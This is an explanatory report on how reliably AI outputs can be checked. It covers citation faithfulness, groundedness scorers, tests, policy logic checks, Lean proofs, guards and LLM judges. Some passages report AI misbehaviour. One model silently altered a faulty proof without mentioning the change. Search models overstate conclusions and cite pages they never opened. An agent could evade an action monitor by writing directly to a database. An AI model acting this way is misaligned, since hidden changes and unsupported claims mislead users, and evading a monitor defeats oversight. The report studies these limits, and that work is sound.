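| Model | Citations not supported by the page | Citations to unsuitable sources | Responses with at least one faulty citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
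| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |

GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media, while Claude Haiku took 13% and 32%, respectively. The last column also counts a rarer fault, in which a page's purpose doesn't suit the question, such as an advertisement cited for a plain fact. The figure in that column rises quickly with the number of citations. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations lacked support, but it averaged 12.7 citations per response, so 62.9% of its responses contained at least one unsupported citation.

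Seo and colleagues found that 71% to 96% of responses contained a faulty citation, depending on the model. They write in one place that up to 96% of users meet a misleading citation, and in another that up to 90% do, but both figures describe responses, and the study didn't follow any users. Only the 96% matches the worst model's result.

An answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it. All ten models correctly answered that ordinary fish oil contains very little vitamin A. On that question, every citation from the two Claude models supported the accompanying text, but 80% to 100% of the citations from Google's models did not.

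The percentages depend heavily on a single judge. On 200 sampled citations, its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim agreed well with those of human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Still, some of its "fabricated" labels are debatable. In one case, GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The figure isn't on the page, but the page gives 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which works out to 99.4% surviving.

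The researchers also couldn't retrieve the pages behind 36.8% of citations. Forums and blogs often blocked the download, which probably lowered the measured share of unsuitable sources. About a quarter of the failures were PDFs and similar files, which often come from official or research sources, so losing them raises that share.

The comparison between companies has a further weakness. For the Claude models, the study lists a field named "cited_text" as the text to check. Anthropic's *web search tool* documentation defines that field as up to 150 characters of the cited page. If the researchers used it that way, they were comparing the source with itself, which would make Claude look more faithful than it is. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation mark, which may include text that the citation was never meant to support. The trade-off still appears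 among the six models from those three companies, which were all checked by the same method.

Other measurements show large differences between models. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tested answers about shopping and gaming, and checked groundedness only in answers that had already met the main requirements. GPT-5.1 passed 70.8% of these checks and Gemini 3 Pro 38.0%. In medicine, Seo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and others that found up to 90% of models' responses lacked full support from their sources.

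### How accurate the checks are

A groundedness check that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements of whether a source supports a generated sentence. The table shows how well four of them distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones, measured by AUC. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in two texts. The entailment model is a general model trained to decide whether one text implies another, and MiniCheck is a small model built to check claims against documents.

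| Test set | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but performed close to chance on LFQA, which has long answers. Long answers alone don't explain the failure, because the model also came first on HAGRID, where answers are long too. HAGRID's sources are short quotations, while LFQA's passages run to about 320 words, so long sources may be the problem. But letting the model read twice as much text at once made no difference, and the cause remains unclear.

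Picking a scorer by its average on other data is also risky. Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on three of the first four test sets and then used it on the remaining one. On average, its AUC there was 0.17 lower than the best available scorer's. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, but it did little better than chance on ExpertQA, where the best of the eight scorers reached an AUC of only 0.62.

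Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, did better as a judge. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four sets, but it cost roughly 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. Companies still can't safely use such models in place of human labels. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items, they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.83) much more than with people (about 0.47). Ding and colleagues recommend that users test several scorers on a human-labelled sample of their own data.

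That advice also applies to commercial checks. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025) report in *ORION Grounded in Context* that the check sold by their employer, Deepchecks, had an F1 score of 0.83 on RAGTruth, a public set of model answers. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, so a check that caught 83% of errors and was right in 83% of its flags would score 0.83. The share of correct flags depends on how common errors are, so the score may not hold on a customer's own traffic.

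### Whether retrieval reduces errors

Despite these limits, giving a model relevant documents does lower its error rate. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites research in which AI tools from the legal publishers Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. The tools made between a fifth and three-fifths fewer errors, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't describe current models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a similar range of 17% to 33% for commercial legal tools, including some marketed as free of hallucinations. Its figure for general models, at least 58%, comes from a separate study, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the effect of retrieval.

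The benefit depends on how the system searches. Fischer and colleagues asked 199 questions about scientific papers and counted unanswered questions as failures. Without tools, the model answered 38.7% correctly. Their full system, which can search repeatedly, read whole papers and look for a supporting quotation before it answers, answered 87.4% correctly. Part of the gain came from internet access, which added 17 to 21 percentage points on the same questions.

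A simpler system, which retrieved a fixed number of passages once and then answered, scored lower than the model alone for all three models tested. Fischer and colleagues observed that it tended to answer even when the passages didn't contain enough information.

Models also overstate their conclusions less when they read whole documents, but mainly when they are instructed to match their claims to the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. When they gave both models the full text of those documents and instructions to be careful about the strength and scope of their claims, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. With the documents alone, it fell only to 23% and 51%, and with the instructions alone, to 26% and 44%.

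## When can a rule, a test or a proof settle whether an output is right?

A rule, test or proof can settle whether an output meets a specification, which is a written statement of what counts as a correct output. It can't settle whether the specification matches what its writer meant. These checks are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same verdict on the same input. They range from rules about an answer's format to proofs that a computer verifies step by step. The stronger checks cover more of what makes an answer right, but all of them pass some wrong outputs.

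### Formats, calculations and lookups

When a model's answer goes to another program, it usually has to fit a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each one can hold. The bank's schema might require an account name, a monthly fee of at least zero and a currency. A validator rejects an answer that leaves out the currency or gives the fee as "ten". A pass guarantees only that the form is right, so if the true fee is $10, an answer of $15 also passes.

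Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. At each step, software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid answer and sets the probability of all others to zero. The output fits the schema unless the model reaches a length limit before finishing. But the model still chooses the values. If a field accepts only numbers, a model that would otherwise have written "not listed" has to make one up, so engineers need to let the schema accept a missing value.

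A model's outputs can be valid in form far more often than they are correct in meaning. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) measured the two separately when twelve models translated English sentences into logical formulas. Its method produced almost no syntax errors, and its formulas preserved the intended meaning 30% better on average than those from the strongest competing method, constrained decoding with a grammar.

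Arithmetic checks can catch a wrong number in a valid form, but what they catch depends on whether the program sets up the sum itself or reuses the model's. In the earlier example, a customer who sends $500 abroad twice in a year pays $130, but the model answers $125. A program that starts from the fee list and the two transfers calculates $120 + $10 and rejects the answer. A program that only rechecks the model's working, "$120 + $5 = $125", accepts the answer because the addition is correct and the working leaves out the second transfer.

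A database lookup guarantees that a value matches a record, but it can be the wrong record. If a student asks a bank's assistant about fees and it says $10 a month, a lookup of the standard account confirms the figure, even though the bank charges students nothing.

### Tests of software

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass guarantees the right result only for the inputs tested. Suppose the bank tests its fee calculator on a customer with no international transfers and on another with one. Code that never charges for more than one transfer passes both tests.

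*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a real case from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The request was to change how the function escape() formats text. One patch did this and passed every existing test, but it left out a matching change needed in urlize(), a function that turns web addresses into links. The developers' tests checked only the output of escape() and never ran urlize().

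SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real tasks from open-source projects, each with the developers' own fix and tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study that found 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, on average across three systems, and another that found 12.75% were wrong among 251 patches from a GPT-4 system.

Stricter tests catch more wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests in two stages. It first finds the code that a fix affects and writes tests that run it. It then writes plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%.

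Some of those 2,184 patches may be correct, because a test can also reject correct code. Before the main experiment, the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test required behaviour specific to the developers' own fix. They revised or removed those tests. OpenAI found the same fault in tests written by developers, who write them to confirm one specific change without other valid solutions in mind. Adding tests lowers the false-acceptance rate α, but tests that are too specific also lower the true-acceptance rate β.

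Code can also behave correctly and still be unfit for use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches (counts as reported by The Decoder). After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches failed at their main task or broke other code, but others were just badly written, so the share rejected is not an error rate. The patches came from systems of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to reviewers as a human developer would.

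### Rules drawn from a policy document

Many organisations have their rules only in ordinary prose, such as a staff handbook or a refund policy. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks turn such a document into logic and test a chatbot's answers against it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the process with a rule about parental leave:

1. **Extracting the rules.** Before the chatbot goes into service, a language model reads the handbook and writes out its variables and rules. One rule says that if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave.
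2. **Translating the answer.** An employee tells the chatbot that she works full-time and joined 18 months ago, and asks whether she qualifies for parental leave. The chatbot says yes. Several language models translate the exchange into premises (full-time is true, months worked is 18) and a claim (eligible is true).
3. **Testing the claim.** An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all hold at once, looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. There is none, so the verdict is "valid".

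If the chatbot had said no, the claim would contradict the rule and the verdict would be "invalid". If the employee hadn't mentioned working full-time, the claim could be true or false, which AWS calls "satisfiable".

The third verdict catches answers that sound right but depend on an unstated assumption. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Amazon's paper on the product, gives the example of a senior who asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season. The chatbot says no. This seems correct, because entry costs $35.75 after the ordinary 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents on the dollar. Using them cuts the discount to 25%, but a visitor who buys $15 worth of credit pays only $35.34 in total. The solver found this case, while two Claude models that judged the answer without a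 solver, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

The solver's reasoning is sound, so the errors come from the translation into logic, which can fail in several ways:

- **A rule can lose its exceptions.** An airline's policy says near the start that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later it exempts passengers whom the airline refused to board. An and colleagues found that the automatic translation had kept the first rule absolute, so the check reported a contradiction when a chatbot correctly promised a refund to such a passenger.
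- **A value can go into the wrong unit.** If the description of a variable says only "how long the employee has worked", the models may not turn "2 years" into 24 months.
- **Part of the text can have no translation.** AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check may call this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The verdict covers only what the models translated, although the system should list the rest as untranslated.

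By default, the check gives a definite verdict only if all the translating models agree. Requiring agreement helps with the second problem unless the models all misread the text in the same way. It doesn't help with a faulty rule, which every later check will apply.

People therefore have to review the rules, and formal rules are hard to read. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied the rules that control who can use which parts of a cloud system. On the hardest part of its user study, reviewers judged changes to the rules correctly 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a tool that summarised exactly which requests the rules allow.

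Amazon's software offers similar help. It links each rule to the sentences it came from, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a feature that revises a policy until it passes the customer's own tests. A policy revised this way can still be wrong about any situation the tests leave out.

### What Amazon's accuracy figure measures

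Amazon advertises the product with a figure of 99%. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) has it in the title. An and colleagues report a similar number for a measure they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

This measure differs from ordinary accuracy because its denominator includes every answer the check rejected, so a check that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also publish the other figures.

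They ran the check three times on each of 377 right and 186 wrong answers about policy documents, for 1,689 decisions in all. The table shows how the results changed with the number of translations that had to agree.

| Agreement required | Wrong answers approved (α) | Right answers approved (β) | Soundness | Errors among approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 98.4% | 7.8% |
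| Two of three | 14 of 558 (2.5%) | 191 of 1,131 (16.9%) | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| All three | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 99.4% | 5.6% |

At its strictest setting, the check has a very low false-acceptance rate but rejects 85% of correct answers. Its verdicts matched the true labels only 42.4% of the time. The residual error rate in the last column is high partly because a third of the test answers were wrong. If the bank's generator is right 95% of the time and the check's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates stay the same, the check would approve about 142 of 1,000 answers, of which about one would be wrong. The bank would have to revise or withhold the other 858, or pass them to staff.

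The two rates may not hold in practice. The researchers made the wrong answers mechanically, by deleting conditions or reversing claims, and they note that real models may make different errors. The rules in this test also came straight from the automatic translation, and no person reviewed them.

Human review of the rules appears to help a check reject more wrong answers and approve more right ones. In a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, the unreviewed rules let through 2 of 18 wrong answers and approved 11 of 44 right ones. After people spent several hours reviewing them, the check let through none of the 18 and approved 20 of the 44. But the test was small, and a check that lets through 15% of wrong answers in the long run would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while fixing the rules.

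Only the airline could answer some questions about its policy. The policy states that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes people who waited and flew anyway. A version of the policy written in logic has to either include or exclude them.

### Machine-checked proof

Proof is the strongest deterministic check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user writes a formal statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If the proof passes and the kernel has no bug, the formal statement is true given those axioms and definitions.

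Language models can now produce such proofs for major open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof, which the models had on October 18, and a Lean version, which they had the next day. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. But someone still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to check that they match the 1991 conjecture.

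Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog where the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes about Lean, shows how easily a formal statement of a theorem can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean omits "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

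That mistake would be discovered, because Lean accepts no proof of a false statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with a subtraction of this kind. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. The proof passed all six kernel checks, although it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

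Mismatches also occur without any intent to mislead. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in early October, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, though it can still be a lot. The startup Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Xena estimates that a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the formal statement is the right one. The models' translations are improving quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's formalisation of 26 textbooks in May 2026 was full of errors, but that Anthropic's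 formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and Axiom's work in November both satisfied outside experts.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but a reader who assumed the Lean check covered the written proof would have learned a false factorisation.

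Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives where the Lean code needs five. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But someone who wants to reuse the lemma as the paper states it can't rely on the Lean check.

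Proofs about software have the same limit. A company could prove that its fee calculator never returns a negative amount, but a calculator that always returned zero would also meet that requirement. The proof may also concern a simplified model of the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the specification and the model becomes the hard part. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents translate a program into another language and prove things about the translation. The paper does not call this end-to-end verification, because nothing formally guarantees that the translation behaves like the original.

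### When a perfect guard can exist

Even when a specification is clear, there may be no program that can check every output against it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that reads the prompt and the output and always returns a verdict. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for any string, whether it is forbidden. The paper proves that if a model can output any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

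One direction is easy. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the guard just runs it.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists, and take any string. Since the model can output anything, some prompt and sequence of random choices produce that string, and a program that tries every combination in turn will eventually find them. The program then gives the guard the prompt and the string, and the guard's verdict is correct because the guard is exact. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

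If a policy is undecidable, every guard for it makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get a guard that makes none, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that never passes a forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

A program can check an output for banned phrases by searching for them. It follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no program can correctly judge every statement of arithmetic as true or false. There is also no general way to check a rule about what a program will do when someone runs it. For example, a program might delete a file only if a long calculation finishes, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a calculation will finish.

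Proofs are useful partly because a program can decide whether a proof is valid, while no guard can pass every true statement of arithmetic and block every false one. Requiring a proof with each statement replaces an undecidable policy with a decidable one, but the system then also rejects true statements for which nobody has supplied a proof.

The theorem is much weaker in practice than its title may suggest, because it counts strings rather than measuring how often a guard errs in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that the average error can be as small as anyone likes. For any pattern of use, some finite list of outputs covers, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on that list never lets a forbidden one through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard always exists, though for an undecidable policy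 no single method can build it from every possible list.

Real models also stop at some maximum length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, if only as a table with a verdict for each output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, that table would need about 10^5000 entries. The theorem doesn't rule out a smaller exact guard for a particular system, but it doesn't help find one.

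### Exact limits on an agent's actions

Rules about actions can be easier to enforce than rules about text. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as by sending messages or issuing refunds. If the bank forbids its agent to close accounts, a monitor between the agent and the bank's systems can check each action just before it happens and block every attempt to close an account, without having to predict what the agent will do.

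Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor stops every forbidden action and never interferes with an agent that sticks to permitted ones. This guarantee requires the bank to name the forbidden actions, and the monitor to see every action and be able to stop it. If the agent can also write directly to the account database, it can close an account there, and a monitor that watches only the official tools will miss it.

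The guarantee also doesn't cover the content of a permitted action. If the agent is allowed to send messages, it can still tell a customer the wrong fee. To stop that, the monitor would have to judge whether the message is true, which brings back the difficulties of checking an answer.

More detailed rules can account for circumstances. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed tool call against a reviewed policy, the current state of the system and the agent's earlier actions. Its developers proved in Lean that the checking procedure is correct, but this guarantees only that decisions follow the formal policy, given the inputs that the system trusts. If a bank allows refunds only for duplicate charges, and its records wrongly list a charge twice, the check will approve a refund that the customer isn't owed.

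## How well does one language model catch another's mistakes?

A second language model, which many papers call a judge, can check answers that no rule, test or proof covers. For example, a bank can't write a rule for whether advice on choosing between two accounts makes sense, but it can have another model assess the advice. However, a judge tends to miss mistakes that it would have made itself, and it misses a larger share of errors when the model that wrote the answer is stronger.

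### How a model checks an answer

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up. The verifier receives the question and the generator's full answer, including the working, but not the correct answer. Its instructions are to look for mistakes, ignore length and style, and explain its reasoning before giving a label, "correct" or "incorrect". Software reads the label and passes or blocks the answer. In one variant the verifier first solves the problem itself, and in another it grades the solution step by step.

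Other verifiers return a score, and the usual way of reading it loses information. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains that the model computes a probability for every possible score, but the software keeps only the most likely one. Suppose a verifier rates two answers from 1 to 5. For the first answer, it gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.1, a 4 a probability of 0.5 and a 5 a probability of 0.4. For the second, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Both answers score 4, although their weighted averages are 4.3 and 3.7.

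Verifiers that judge answers directly usually err towards accepting them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One exception, a small model trained specifically to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting correct ones, however, and a generator's real mistakes may be harder to spot.

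A model can also write a program that does the checking, but these programs tend to make the opposite error, rejecting valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested how well 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write such programs. In all 36 combinations of model and settings, the programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections it analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Some models had tested their program only on solutions that met its unjustified requirements, and others had never checked that it could accept any solution.

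### When checking is easier than solving

The main argument for using a verifier is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. Solving an equation may take a page of algebra, while checking the solution takes one substitution. In such cases, a verifier can be reliable even if it could not have found the answer.

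This advantage disappears when a problem has no short test. The verifier then has to solve the problem again, and it can make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the generator's. As problems got harder, the verifier's own answer was wrong more often, and it rejected correct work that disagreed with that answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake.

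### How the strength of each model matters

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers. They took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions from 12 benchmarks. Each model answered every question 64 times, and the verifiers then judged eight of those 64 answers, half of them correct where possible.

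The researchers defined a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models got it right. Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers (the true-acceptance rate, β) on easier questions. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of wrong answers they caught, which depended much more on the generator. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one, so its false-acceptance rate α rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

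The comparison used only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once, so harder questions don't explain the difference. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, which come from the same company and may share some habits. Weak generators more often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic mistakes, which a verifier can see in the answer. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

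A company that improves its generator could therefore see little reduction in the errors that get past the check. Suppose the bank replaces a generator that gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong with one that gets 20 wrong. In an extreme case, α, the share of errors the check misses, rises from 0.32 to 0.83, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B. About 17 errors would then reach customers, compared with 16 before.

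Stronger verifiers were more accurate on average, but the gain depended on the question. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Random guessing scores 50%. On questions of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard knowledge and reasoning questions it barely rose.

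GPT-4o was also hardly more useful in some cases than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller verifier. When problems were very easy or very hard, or when answers came from strong generators, filtering with either verifier raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. Weaker generators benefited more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger, more accurate Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

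These models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison with frontier models, though work from 2026 supports parts of it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models check language models' proofs for olympiad problems. The open models came within about 10% of the frontier models in balanced accuracy, but their verdicts were up to 25% less consistent. Combining verdicts from several differently worded prompts closed much of the gap. This fits the finding that a stronger verifier doesn't always help much, but the study did not measure how the generator's strength affects detection.

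*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also found that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass a fixed check more often, and it advises remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examined whether seven models' explanations of their answers helped a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and those with more training after the initial stage were much more accurate, but their explanations made errors no easier to detect, and sometimes harder. Adding relevant outside information helped, while changing an explanation's style or adding well-calibrated expressions of doubt made little difference.

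### A model's own errors

The cheapest way to check a model's answers is to have the same model do it, since the company already runs it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model answered a question and then judged its answer in a new session, where it saw the image, the question and the answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The rate would probably be lower on other subjects, because in a separate comparison of five models, the rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

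Those models might have been lenient with every answer, not just their own. To test this, the researchers collected wrong answers from all six and had every model judge all of them, without telling it which model had written which. Their statistical analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors. Depending on the verifier, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own.

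Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an eightfold increase in odds raises the probability less than eightfold. A verifier that accepts 30% of other models' errors has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.32 gives odds of 0.99, which is a probability of about 50%. Multiplying by 8.53 gives odds of 3.66, or about 79%. If 50 of the bank's 1,000 answers were wrong, this verifier would accept 15 of the wrong answers if another model wrote them, and 25 to 39 if it wrote them itself.

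Hiding the original answer doesn't solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time, and in those cases comparing the two answers only confirms the error. The verdicts also didn't depend closely on the image. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and type of task, 66.4% of the mistaken acceptances and 70.4% of the correct ones did not change.

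Images often offer no equivalent of substituting a solution back into an equation. To check whether a scan shows two lesions or three, a model has to count them, which is the original task. Jin and colleagues therefore designed a method called MirageCheck, which turns an accepted answer into a narrower test:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. It then writes a neutral question about whatever visible detail separates the two answers. If one says two lesions and the other three, the question might ask for the position of every lesion.
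2. A new session answers that question from the image, without seeing either of the earlier answers.
3. The model decides which of the two answers this observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if the observation supports the original answer.

MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method in the study. Part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones. The published averages imply that MirageCheck accepted about 62% of correct answers, compared with about 74% for the other method. MirageCheck was still a weak check, as balanced accuracy rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%.

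### Review by a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared same-model and cross-model reviews of ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude and three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reviewed the material in 900 sessions. A program compared each reviewer's comments with the planted errors by location, key words and type of error.

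The main comparison was between pairs of reviews. The Claude reviews in the table ran in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced the work. The comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews leaves out one item because a session failed, so it covers 145 errors.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
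| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, significantly more than two reviews by Claude but not significantly more than two by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model, since one GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. The two models also found different errors, with only 35 of the 85 appearing in both reviews. Both reviews missed another 65 errors.

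Whether an outside model reviewed better than Claude also depended on the material. On code, Claude had an F1 score of 40.7% when it reviewed in a new session, and GPT-5.4 had 37.2%. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, scored 24.0% overall when it also saw the original request, below Claude's 28.6%.

Outside models also raise some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. Using a keyword-based count, Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from cross-model reviews to this cause. In 136 of those, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist.

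Song earlier reported that a model finds more errors in its own work when it reviews it in a new session. The new analysis reduces that advantage to 1.5 percentage points of F1 (28.6% in a new session against 27.1% in the same session), which is not statistically significant. It leaves out one set of same-session reviews because Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them, since 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. A second review by Claude in the same session had an F1 of 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new session.

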